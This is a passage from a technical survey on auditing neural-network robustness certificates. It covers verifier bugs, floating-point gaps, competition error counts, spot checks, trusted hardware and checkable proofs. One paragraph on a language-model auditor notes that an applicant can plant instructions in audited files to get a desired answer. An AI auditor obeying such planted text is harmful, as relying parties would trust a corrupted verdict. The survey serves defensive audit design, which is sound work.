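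The training data is a bigger problem. The applicant commits to it before the seed exists, but nobody checks where it came from. Luck and colleagues show that the privacy guarantee fails if several records hold the same person's data, since the noise is calibrated to the influence of only one record. With ten records for one person, the certified factor of 1.73 still holds for each record, but the factor for the person rises to e^5.5 ≈ 245, and the allowance δ grows too. This can happen even with a fair seed, correct noise and a valid proof, because the theorem assumes that each person contributes one record.

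Shamsabadi and colleagues argue that an applicant who cannot control the seed has less reason to manipulate the data. This seems right for someone who wants to steer the outcome of training by a lucky draw, but it does not apply to the duplicated records, which weaken privacy under any seed. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest adding a proof that nobody manipulated the data before the commitment. Luck and colleagues sketch one way to do this, in which every person signs their own record and the applicant proves that each record carries a different person's signature. They leave an efficient version, and its security against other kinds of forged data, to future work. Someone would also still have to check that the signers are real, separate people.

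## What must be trusted when the applicant supplies the verifier

A verifier that proves local robustness exactly needs no random noise, so the applicant has no seed to choose. But the applicant can still choose the software, its settings and the machine, and may submit only a file containing the word "holds". The reliability of that result depends on the trusted computing base, which includes everything from the file that states the property to the code that prints the answer.

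### Why a "holds" answer is hard to check

An auditor can confirm a violation by running the counterexample, even if the tool that found it was faulty or dishonest, but a verifier that reports that a property holds usually gives the auditor nothing to run. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, therefore consider a verifier's bugs and rounding errors more serious when it reports that the property holds.

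To show that no input in a region gives a wrong output, the verifier has to rule out every case. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged (the unit is then "active") and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula. The networks in ACAS Xu, a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 such units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Verifiers use bounds to discard huge groups of combinations, but one wrong step can discard a group that contains a counterexample.

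Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that verification is NP-complete even for simple networks. If a network violates the property being checked, there is always short evidence of this in the form of a counterexample. No known method gives short evidence in every case where the property holds, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

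### The parts behind the answer

| Part | How it can lead to a false certificate | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Property file | It describes a smaller region, a weaker requirement or no inputs at all | A second program that regenerates the file from x₀, ε and the label |
| Model loader | The tool misreads a layer and verifies a different network | Identical inputs run through the tool's network and the deployed one |
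| Preprocessing | The proof covers scaled inputs, but the report states ε for raw ones | Conversion of ε back to the units of the raw input |
| Solver and tolerances | A bug or a rounding error discards a case that contains a counterexample | Test problems with known answers, or a proof that another program can check |
| Hardware arithmetic | The deployed network rounds differently from the network in the proof | A bound on the rounding error in deployment |
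| Time limit | A script counts unfinished cases as "holds" | Raw logs with a status and running time for each case |
| Output code | The program prints "holds" whatever the solver found | Properties with known violations, mixed into the list |

Errors in the property file are easy to overlook. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line definition of robustness turns into a couple of thousand lines for a small image classifier. The writer also has to negate the property, because the file lists the conditions a counterexample would meet. If a slip makes these conditions contradict each other, no input can meet them, and even a sound verifier returns "holds". The auditor can catch some of these slips by checking that x₀ meets the input conditions. Tools may also read the same file differently. Ladner and colleagues report that under the old file format every team had to write its own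 parser, and that the parsers accepted slightly different syntax. The new version has a formal grammar.

The model file has a similar problem. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation of ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, explains the convolution operator in a single sentence, without a mathematical definition. Conversion to ONNX is still largely manual, and nobody verifies it. As a safeguard, one of the competing tools, Act, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the computed bounds. An output outside the bounds reveals an error somewhere in the tool.

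The proof applies to the values that enter the network, so preprocessing affects what it guarantees about the original image. Suppose the software divides pixel values by 0.25 before they enter the network. A radius of 0.01 after the division corresponds to 0.0025 before it, so a report that states 0.01 for the original image overstates the certified radius by a factor of four.

How a script counts timeouts can also change the reported certified accuracy a lot. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 60.28%, for which α,β-CROWN left 14.33% of the test images undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A script that counted the undecided images as certified would report 74.61%.

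### Proofs over real numbers and deployed arithmetic

Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that computes with real numbers. Carefully built ones round their bounds outwards, so that rounding inside the verifier can't invalidate the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call such a verifier theoretically sound. They prove that it may still be wrong about the deployed network, mainly because the result of a long sum on a computer depends on the order of the additions.

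In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the computer can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same numbers give 1. Graphics chips split long sums into parts that they add in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. The order may also change from one run to the next.

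Let f(x) be the score of the right class minus the highest other score, in exact arithmetic. Let r(x) be the set of all values that the deployed network can produce for this difference. The verifier proves the first of these statements, but a relying party needs the second:

f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in the ball

z ≥ 0 for all z in r(x), for all x in the ball that the computer can represent

Szász and colleagues show that bounds from interval arithmetic cover the deployed network if it always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, some sums can fall outside the computed interval. To test the practical effect, they built networks whose accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98% to 0.1% in certain deployment environments, and every verifier they tried missed some of them.

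In ordinary networks, rounding differences are tiny and matter only where two classes have almost equal scores. But Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and not on another.

A proof with some room to spare can close the gap. If the verifier shows that f(x) ≥ m throughout the ball, and the deployed value never differs from f(x) by more than m, the property also holds in deployment. Numerical analysis provides a suitable error bound for sums. If a computer adds n products t₁, …, tₙ in any order, the result is off by at most about

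n · u · (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.006. The verifier has to carry these errors through all later layers, which loosens its bounds. If the errors become too large, it fails to certify, which is safer than a false certificate. The formula assumes that the computer really does add these products. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that libraries may switch to other convolution methods, such as Winograd's or one based on Fourier transforms, and these need their own error bounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) takes up the problem for certificates that limit how fast a network's output can change.

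The order of addition doesn't affect the results of networks that compute with whole numbers, unless a sum exceeds the available range, but these networks require different verification methods. Another option is to limit the certificate to a named environment. The 2026 competition did this for counterexamples, which the organisers replayed with fixed versions of the ONNX software on an ordinary processor. This makes the check repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results in other environments.

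### How often honest tools go wrong

The competition reports count each tool's incorrect results, which include both false "holds" answers and invalid or missing counterexamples, so the totals can overstate the number of false proofs. The table covers the main track. Definite answers are all "holds" and "violated" answers, right or wrong, summed over all tools.

| Competition | Definite answers | Incorrect results | Largest share |
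|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, exact check of counterexamples | 13,174 | 62 | SobolBox, 55 |
| 2025, tolerance of one millionth | 13,174 | 495 | SobolBox, 437 |
| 2026 | 25,515 | 1,135 | Agate, 955 |

For 2024, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 403 incorrect results for the tool Marabou.

The large numbers of incorrect results have specific causes. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. Such a bug lowers the tool's score but doesn't make it certify anything false. Without Agate, the 2026 error rate is 0.7%. SobolBox samples the network and answers "holds" if the sampled outputs look safe, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. Vibecheck, PyRAT and three other tools had no incorrect results.

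The two rows for 2025 come from the same runs. The tolerance let the organisers accept counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. All 433 additional errors were "holds" answers that these counterexamples contradicted. Excluding SobolBox, the tolerance raised the error rate from 0.06% to 0.5%. Whether a verifier was wrong can therefore depend on how strictly someone reads the property. In 2026, the organisers stopped counting such near misses against "holds" answers.

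These counts can also miss false proofs, because a false "holds" answer is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using 26 small networks trained with 206 known counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. Any "holds" answer for one of these cases must be wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave up to 10 wrong answers, depending on their settings, and the 2023 version of Marabou gave 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but they could not read the transformer networks that account for 20 of the cases.

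The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. It computed them as if the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlapped or left gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the way it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program.

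The 2026 competition included a later version of this benchmark with 60 cases. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, received one.

### Altered tools, convenient settings and convenient tools

An applicant who wants a false certificate could alter the verifier, for example to make it skip a difficult case. An auditor can detect this by comparing the applicant's copy with the official release.

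That comparison does not help if the applicant runs the official program with convenient settings. PyRAT's team states that the tool is safe against rounding errors on ordinary processors, but it can also run on graphics chips. Another tool, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Settings can also determine whether a bug matters. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN wrongly certified all nine cases when it split the problem by the state of the network's units, and six when it split by input ranges. The auditor should therefore fix the settings in advance, or at least require the settings file and a list of the modes that the developers consider sound. A longer time limit does no harm, because it only gives a sound verifier more time to find a proof.

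The applicant can also try several official tools and submit any result of "holds". This is harmless if all of the tools are sound, since a proof from one remains valid even if another runs out of time. But if some have bugs, the applicant can exploit a bug in any of them. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, an applicant free to choose among the tools could have obtained false certificates for 39 of the 206 cases, or 19%. Lowering α, which helps against seed selection, does not help here because a bug produces the same wrong answer on every run.

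A benchmark of vision transformers shows how hard it can be to judge such an answer. In 2023, Marabou reported "holds" for every property in it and no other tool found a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, Act reported "holds" for all 200 properties on a benchmark of the same kind, while the next best tool managed 123. Again nobody found a counterexample, so Act received full marks. An auditor would have good reason to ask for more evidence, because Act proved far fewer properties than the leading tools on several other image benchmarks, though it may handle vision transformers better.

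The number of tools to choose from is also growing. Vibecheck's developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. An auditor can limit the effect of this choice by agreeing on a short list before anyone runs a tool, requiring every tool's results, and letting one valid counterexample override any number of "holds" answers. Agreement between tools is better evidence if they share no code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, for example, agreed on false answers because they used the same library.

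### Build records

Build records let a relying party identify the program, model and settings a certificate refers to. The simplest record is an identifier that version-control software computes from the source files and their history, so any change to the code changes the identifier. Ladner and colleagues list such an identifier for 12 of the 13 tools in 2026. For the other tool, the winner α,β-CROWN, they list only a repository.

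An identifier specifies a tool's source code but not the libraries it runs with, and someone may record the wrong identifier. The reports for 2025 and 2026 give the same identifier for NeuralSAT, yet its incorrect results rose from 5 to 94. Readers can't tell from the record whether the team entered the same code and it ran on new benchmarks or with different libraries, or whether the second report contains an outdated identifier.

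Pinning the source code doesn't show that the program on the applicant's machine was built from it. Developers can make this checkable with a reproducible build. They remove whatever makes two builds differ, such as time stamps and folder names, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same compiler and libraries gets the same file, bit for bit. If independent parties build the program and their files match the applicant's, the applicant can't have altered it without also changing the public source or corrupting something that all the builders share, such as the compiler. Many verifiers consist largely of Python code, which needs no separate compilation, so the builders have to compare the whole environment, including packages and drivers.

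Closed-source software limits this comparison. The six best-placed tools in 2026 all depend on it, at least for some benchmarks. Three use Gurobi, two use MATLAB, and PyRAT is itself closed source. Outsiders can check that their copy of such software matches everyone else's, but they can't rebuild it from source.

A signed build record saves the relying party from having to build the program itself. The operator of a build service signs a statement naming the source, the compiler, the libraries and the hash of the finished program. The signature identifies who vouches for the build and makes later changes to the statement detectable. If the applicant runs the build service, however, the relying party still has only the applicant's own claim to rely on.

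The certificate should list hashes of the model, the preprocessing code, the property file, the settings and the verifier. A relying party can then check whether the model in use is the one named in the certificate. If the weights are secret, a commitment should replace the model's hash. But an applicant can put correct hashes next to an invented result, so the list doesn't show that anyone ran the verifier.

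A tool built faithfully from its source can still be unsound. Before the fix to auto_LiRPA, independent builders could have produced copies of α,β-CROWN from the official source with valid signatures and matching hashes, and every copy would have made the same mistake with average pooling.

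## Repeating the certification run independently

Re-execution means repeating all or part of the certification run on systems the applicant does not control. It lets an auditor compare the results, which is useful because hashes and build records cannot show that anyone ran the verifier.

### Full re-execution

To repeat a whole run, the auditor needs everything that influenced the result:

- the model's weights and the preprocessing code
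- the property file, with the norm and the radius
- the test points and their labels
- the verifier's build, settings and time limits
- for smoothing, σ, n, α, the seed and the rule that turns the seed into noise

If the results match, the auditor knows that the applicant did not invent them, get them from an altered verifier or count timeouts as passes. For smoothing, a match also shows that the votes came from the stated seed. But the auditor will not notice errors that both runs share. The second run gives the same misleading result if the applicant picked easy test points, selected a favourable seed or wrote contradictory conditions into the property file, or if the official verifier has a bug.

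Repeating a smoothing run takes as much computation as the original. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at the speed Cohen and colleagues reached takes over 1,500 hours on one GPU. The auditor can avoid most of that computation by using Voráček's sequential method to test only whether each point reaches the required radius. The auditor can also draw fresh noise, so that the applicant's seed no longer matters. The two runs then can't be compared vote by vote, so the auditor relies on the new votes instead of the applicant's certificate.

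Park and colleagues reduce the computation further by training a second network to predict the vote share from a single run on the clean input. They subtract a safety margin from the prediction and compute the radius from the result. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, while one run replaced up to 10,000. An auditor can repeat that run with very little computation but learns little from it, because the guarantee depends on the margin. The margin is valid only if someone computed it on inputs that were drawn independently from the population and not used to train the second network. To check it, the auditor would have to collect such inputs and do the full sampling on each.

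The time needed for deterministic verification varies much more between cases. In the 2025 competition, the time limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours, for example 100 cases of 3.6 minutes each. Outside the competition, a single case can take several days, according to a benchmark description in Kaulen and colleagues' report. But the auditor has to repeat only the cases that the applicant reports as "holds", since undecided cases do not count towards certified accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network that α,β-CROWN left undecided on 14.33% of images after 1,000 seconds each, this saves almost 17 days of computing per 10,000 images. If the auditor's machine is slower than the applicant's, it may run out of time on a case that the applicant proved, so the auditor should allow extra time before suspecting fraud.

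### Repeating a random sample

An auditor can also repeat only some of the cases. If a share q of the reported certificates is false and the auditor repeats m of them, chosen at random, the probability of catching at least one false certificate is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

The table shows this probability together with the computing time for smoothing at 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

| Certificates repeated | 10% false | 1% false | 0.1% false | Computing time |
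|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% | 55 minutes |
| 300 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% | 9 hours |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% | 4 days |

The number of certificates the auditor needs to repeat hardly depends on the length of the list. Suppose the applicant reports certificates for 7,000 of 10,000 points, and the auditor repeats 300 of the 7,000, chosen at random, without finding a false one. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the 7,000 are false, so the certified share of the list is at least 69.3%, compared with the reported 70%.

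Spot checks protect this average much better than they protect any particular certificate. If exactly one of the 7,000 is false, 300 checks have only about a 4% chance of finding it. The auditor must also reject the whole list after finding a single false certificate, because an applicant who can simply correct the entry loses nothing by cheating.

The applicant must commit to all results before anyone knows which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could run only those cases honestly. A hash tree makes this practical. The applicant hashes every result, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. After receiving the root, the auditor draws the sample, ideally using randomness that neither side can control. The applicant then reveals the chosen results and the few neighbouring hashes the auditor needs to recompute the root.

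*TensorCommitments* (2026), a scheme for checking language model outputs, relies on the same order. Its bound holds even if the applicant knows how the auditor selects the checks, because the auditor draws them at random after the root is fixed. *NanoZK* (2026) sets the same condition for an auditor who checks proofs for only some of a network's layers. If one layer is false and the auditor checks a random quarter of the layers, the probability of catching it is 25%. Ten independent draws raise that probability to 94%.

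Spot checks within a single run are less reassuring than spot checks across a list. One false certificate among thousands barely changes the certified share, but one wrong number inside a network can change its answer. *TensorCommitments* gives the probability of detecting errors in a layer as at least

p · (1 − (1 − ρ)^k),

where p is the probability that the auditor selects the layer, ρ the share of its numbers that are wrong and k the number of values checked. Even if the auditor is certain to select the layer, 300 checks find one wrong number among 10,000 only about 3% of the time.

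### Why honest runs differ

Two honest runs may not match exactly, because the order of additions affects rounding. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), a main cause is how specialised units in graphics chips add numbers, a process outsiders do not always fully know. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order can also change with server load. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists differences in numerical precision and hardware errors as obstacles.

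In smoothing, such differences change a vote only when two classes have almost equal scores. An auditor might therefore accept the applicant's count if it is within, say, ten votes of the auditor's own. The effect of this tolerance on the radius depends on the count. If 1,000 of 100,000 votes go to other classes, ten votes change the radius by about 0.004σ. If the vote is unanimous, losing ten votes reduces the radius from 3.81σ to 3.49σ. The auditor can remove any advantage to the applicant by computing the radius from the least favourable count within the tolerance.

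This correction works because the auditor compares final results. In many protocols, the applicant instead submits the output of every layer, and the auditor checks the layers one by one. If x is the input, yᵢ the reported output of layer i and Lᵢ the function that layer computes, the auditor accepts when

y₀ = x and ‖yᵢ − Lᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)‖∞ ≤ δ for every layer i.

Each check starts from the previous layer's reported output, which may already be slightly wrong. Zamir (2026) proves in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* that tiny errors in every layer can produce a large error at the end.

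The theorem shows that for any ReLU network whose outputs stay between −R and R, and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a second network with the same number of layers and exactly the same output on every input. But for the second network, the applicant can produce a list of layer outputs that passes every check and ends at any chosen value between −R and R. With δ = 0, only the correct list passes.

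The second network need not look unusual. In Zamir's example, which has 20 layers and a tolerance of 0.001 (roughly the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic), the added weights have ordinary sizes. No test of the outputs can distinguish the two networks, and every robustness certificate for one also holds for the other. An applicant who commits to the second network could still get false votes accepted in a smoothing run, because every vote depends on a final output that the layer checks do not determine.

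The theorem does not show that ordinary networks are this sensitive, but Zamir argues that an auditor must not assume the network is ordinary, because the applicant builds it. An auditor who computes all layers from the input avoids the problem, because the applicant then supplies no intermediate values. Otherwise, the auditor needs a bound on how errors grow through that network. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its system for proving randomly chosen parts of a language model's run. The detection rates apply to steps that violate the encoded rules, and the system gives no guarantee against a run that satisfies every rule but still differs from the reference run.

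### Making runs match exactly

Zero tolerance is fair to an honest applicant only if two honest runs agree to the last bit. Whole-number arithmetic achieves this on any hardware, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. But Zamir notes that translating a network into exact arithmetic can require a lot of resources and can distort what the network computes. The certificate then covers the translated network, so the applicant must deploy that version. *Seal, Then Sample* uses whole numbers, but its rules for one type of step accept a range of values, and it is an open question whether they all lead to the same output.

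A network can still use floating-point numbers if it runs on bitwise-reproducible kernels. Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip, and these always add in the same order. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that outputs matched in 100% of tests on the same type of chip, including on different machines and with different numbers of chips. Between two generations of Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, the match rate was 0%. Faulty memory also caused differences until the developers required error-correcting memory.

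With such kernels, an auditor can run the model once and check for an exact match, but only with the same software and type of chip. *DiFR* therefore predicts that services with mixed hardware will still need statistical checks. For a certificate, the restriction seems acceptable because the auditor can usually rent one machine of the stated type. It may become a problem years later, when that type is hard to find.

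### A verifier on the applicant's premises

So far, the auditor has needed the weights, which the model owner may want to keep secret. Chaki, Schallhart and Veith (2007) addressed the same conflict for ordinary software in *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*. A supplier sells a program, such as a car's control software, but keeps the source code secret, while the customer wants proof that the program came from source code that passed an agreed verifier. Their solution is a dedicated server called the amanat, after the noble hostages who once guaranteed contracts. The customer controls what the server computes, and the supplier controls everything it sends out.

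1. The customer gives the server a private signing key. The server then stands in a sealed box at the supplier's site or in a third party's building, and all its connections run through a machine that the supplier controls.
2. Both sides agree on a verifier and a compiler. The customer signs these tools, and the server accepts no others.
3. The server generates the random numbers for its future signatures and sends them to the supplier in encrypted form.
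4. The supplier sends the source code. The server verifies and compiles it, signs the finished program together with the verdict, and reveals the random number behind that signature.
5. The supplier repeats the computation, checks the random number and decides whether to forward the result. The customer then checks the signature.

Without the third step, the server could choose its random numbers after reading the source code and hide information about the code in the signature. The numbers are encrypted because a supplier who knew them in advance might be able to forge signatures. Chaki and colleagues prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that the source code stays secret. Their proof that the program and the verdict came from the same source code needs standard assumptions about encryption and signatures.

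The design carries over to neural networks with some changes. The weights replace the source code, and the server would sign a hash of them, or a commitment, because it cannot hand over the model. The supplier must be able to reproduce the server's results, so the tools must be deterministic. Chaki and colleagues handle randomized tools by adding seeds to the source code. In a smoothing audit, that would let the applicant choose the seed, so a jointly generated seed would be needed instead. The supplier can also discard a bad verdict, revise the source code and try again without telling the customer. An auditor would therefore want every signed verdict to include the number of attempts.

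The customer has to trust the seal and the physical security of the server. A broken seal would let the supplier read the signing key and sign anything. Both sides also have to trust the agreed verifier, because the server signs whatever answer the verifier gives. The applicant may supply hints that speed up the proof, but only if a wrong hint cannot turn a failure into a pass.

### Audits in trusted hardware

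A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It does much the same job as the sealed box. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that traces back to the chip maker. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the chip's design, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the chip maker.

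In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use this technology to test the safety of language models. The auditor sends encrypted test code and data to the protected area, and the applicant sends the encrypted model. The software runs the test and publishes the result with hashes of the model, the code and the data. When customers later use the model, each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

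The prototype ran on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) cost $5.80 in the protected area, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The prototype also required a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The hardware can attest that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but a robustness certificate for the copy does not cover the original.

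Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected graphics chips could not yet work together, but the hardware has since improved. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between several chips and attest the whole arrangement.

These audits depend on the chip maker's keys staying secret. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted such keys from systems with Intel and AMD processors. Someone with these keys can also run AI workloads outside the protection of Nvidia's chips. The researchers needed physical access to the machine, so an applicant should not host the hardware that certifies its own model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result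 more reliable but the weights less secure, because breaking any one of the systems is enough to leak them.

Attestation identifies the program that ran, but that program may have bugs. This matters especially in Rowstron (2026), *Agentic Witnessing*, where a language model does the auditing. A program in the protected area uses the model to inspect secret files and answers a relying party's questions with true, false, unsure or error. With four possible answers and a limit of 40 questions, a session can reveal at most 80 bits about the files. The applicant must hash all files beforehand, so it cannot change them during the audit.

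Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers. When asked whether the code implemented the paper, it answered yes for 18, partly for two and no for one. When given a randomly chosen wrong paper instead, it answered no in all 21 cases. Three other questions were only about the code, such as whether it seemed complete and tested, so the choice of paper should not have affected the answers. But 18 of the 63 answers changed. The system is too unreliable to decide whether a network is robust, though it might help an auditor find preprocessing code that does not match the report.

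The experiment only emulated the trusted hardware, and the language model ran on a remote service that the attestation does not cover. The applicant therefore has to trust the service with parts of the secret files, and the relying party has to trust its answers. An applicant can also plant instructions for the language model in the files. The signed record would preserve evidence of this, but the applicant might still get the desired answer.

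### What a second verifier adds

Repeating a run with the same verifier also repeats its bugs, whereas a different verifier may find a counterexample or prove the property in another way. Agreement between two verifiers is stronger evidence the more independent they are. Suppose two verifiers each wrongly certify 1% of the cases in which the property is false. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of these cases, but both can be wrong in as many as 1% if the errors come from a shared library, as they did for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

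An auditor should not treat a second verifier's failure to find a counterexample as confirmation. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the verifiers missed most of the hidden counterexamples, so a second tool would often not have contradicted a false "holds" answer. Requiring a second proof is stricter but certifies fewer cases. In the main track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted 1,493 "holds" answers from the winner, α,β-CROWN, 1,382 from NeuralSAT and 1,074 from PyRAT. PyRAT could therefore have confirmed at most 72% of α,β-CROWN's answers. NeuralSAT could have confirmed up to 93%, but it uses the same library as α,β-CROWN to compute bounds.

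Separately written tools can also share a method. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on case splitting combined with linear bounds computed on GPUs. If two teams implement the same mistaken formula for a type of layer, their tools will give the same wrong answer.

An auditor can run test cases with known answers on the exact build and settings that produced the certificate, without relying on agreement between tools. One benchmark in the 2025 competition turns 100 logic puzzles into networks. Half of the puzzles are solvable and half are not, so the right verdict is known in advance. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build networks and inputs that are provably robust. This method revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

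Even tools that share no code and pass such tests can share an assumption. All the leading verifiers that Szász and colleagues know of check properties under exact arithmetic, so they can all report that a property holds when it does not hold for the deployed network.

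## Proofs that a small checker can validate

An auditor who compares several verifiers still has to judge how independent they are. A checkable certificate avoids that question. The verifier outputs a proof with its "holds" answer, and a separate, smaller program checks every step. If the proof is valid, the property holds regardless of the verifier's bugs or the settings the applicant chose. The checker therefore replaces the verifier in the trusted computing base.

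Requiring a proof is worthwhile because checking one takes much less code than finding one. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, put the size of verification tools at more than 20,000 lines. A verifier has to decide which case to split next and how to tighten its bounds, while a checker only checks the steps it is given. Requiring proofs also stops a model owner from benefiting by choosing among buggy tools. A sound checker would have rejected all 39 false certificates that this choice allowed in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, because a false statement has no valid proof.

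### A complete proof for a network with two units

Suppose we want to prove that the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) satisfies f(x) < 1.5 for all inputs from −1 to 1. Let a and b be the outputs of the two units, so the network's output is y = a + b. A counterexample would be an input with y ≥ 1.5, and the proof has to show that none exists.

Bounding each unit separately is not enough. Each is at most 1, which only shows that y is at most 2. The proof therefore splits on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, the first unit is active and the second inactive, so a = x and b = 0. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x. Only linear constraints remain in each case, and the proof gives a multiplier for each:

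| Constraint | Source | Multiplier if x ≥ 0 | Multiplier if x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y − 1.5 ≥ 0 | A counterexample | 1 | 1 |
| a + b − y = 0 | Output layer | 1 | 1 |
| a − x = 0 | First unit active | −1 | not available |
| b = 0 | Second unit inactive | −1 | not available |
| a = 0 | First unit inactive | not available | −1 |
| b + x = 0 | Second unit active | not available | −1 |
| 1 − x ≥ 0 | Input range | 1 | 0 |
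| x + 1 ≥ 0 | Input range | 0 | 1 |

For x ≥ 0, the checker multiplies and adds:

(y − 1.5) + (a + b − y) − (a − x) − b + (1 − x) = −0.5.

The constraints require this sum to be at least 0, but it equals −0.5, so no counterexample has x ≥ 0. The sum for x ≤ 0 is also −0.5, so no counterexample has x ≤ 0 either. Every input falls into one of these two cases, so the claim is true.

The proof consists of the split and the two columns of multipliers, and checking it doesn't require knowing how the multipliers were found. Multipliers for equations can have either sign, but those for inequalities must not be negative, because a negative factor would reverse the inequality. With this rule, a counterexample to the claim would satisfy every constraint and therefore their weighted sum, so the sum could not be a contradiction. For the false claim f(x) < 0.9, the same multipliers give 0.1 ≥ 0, which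 is true and so doesn't prove the claim.

Conversely, if a finite list of linear constraints has no solution, then by the Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, the constraints can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to give a contradiction. Every case that a verifier correctly rules out by linear reasoning therefore has a proof of this kind.

### Marabou's proof trees

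In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce such proofs, and they knew of no earlier neural network verifier that did. Marabou uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints that repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. Every equation it derives is a combination of the original ones, so Marabou can record the multipliers as it runs.

It stores them compactly by separating equations from bounds. Let V be the list of all variables, with equations A·V = 0 and bounds l ≤ V ≤ u. The proof for a case is a vector w with one number per equation. Combining the equations with these weights gives a single equation c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0. The checker computes the largest value that the left side can take,

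Σ cᵢuᵢ over all cᵢ > 0, plus Σ cᵢlᵢ over all cᵢ < 0,

and accepts if it is negative. In the example with x ≥ 0, the equations are a + b − y = 0 and a − x = 0, and w = (1, −1) combines them into b − y + x = 0. Since b ≤ 0, y ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ 1, the left side is at most −0.5. Two numbers are enough here, because the checker can work out the multipliers for the bounds by itself.

A larger network needs many splits, which form a proof tree. The root holds the original query, meaning the network together with the conditions for a counterexample. Each split adds two branches, and each leaf holds a vector. The checker then proceeds as follows:

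1. Confirm that the root matches the query.
2. At each split, confirm that the two branches cover both states of a ReLU unit in the network.
3. Add the equations and bounds of the current branch.
4. Check every lemma on the branch against a list of permitted rules.
5. At each leaf, compute the largest value and confirm that it is negative.

The lemmas cover reasoning that linear combinations can't express. The sign of x settled both units in the example, but Marabou splits on one unit at a time. Once it makes the first unit active, x is at least 0 and the second unit's input, −x, is at most 0. The second unit must then output 0, which follows from the definition of ReLU rather than from any sum of equations. Marabou records this step as a bound-tightening lemma containing a vector that proves −x ≤ 0, the name of the rule and the new bound b ≤ 0. Later vectors can use that bound.

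A checker would also need rules for CROWN's sloping lines. On this input range, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, which together give y ≤ 1 without any split. The checker would have to confirm that each line is never below its unit's output on that range. The auditor has to agree to the list of rules beforehand, because a single wrong rule could let false proofs pass.

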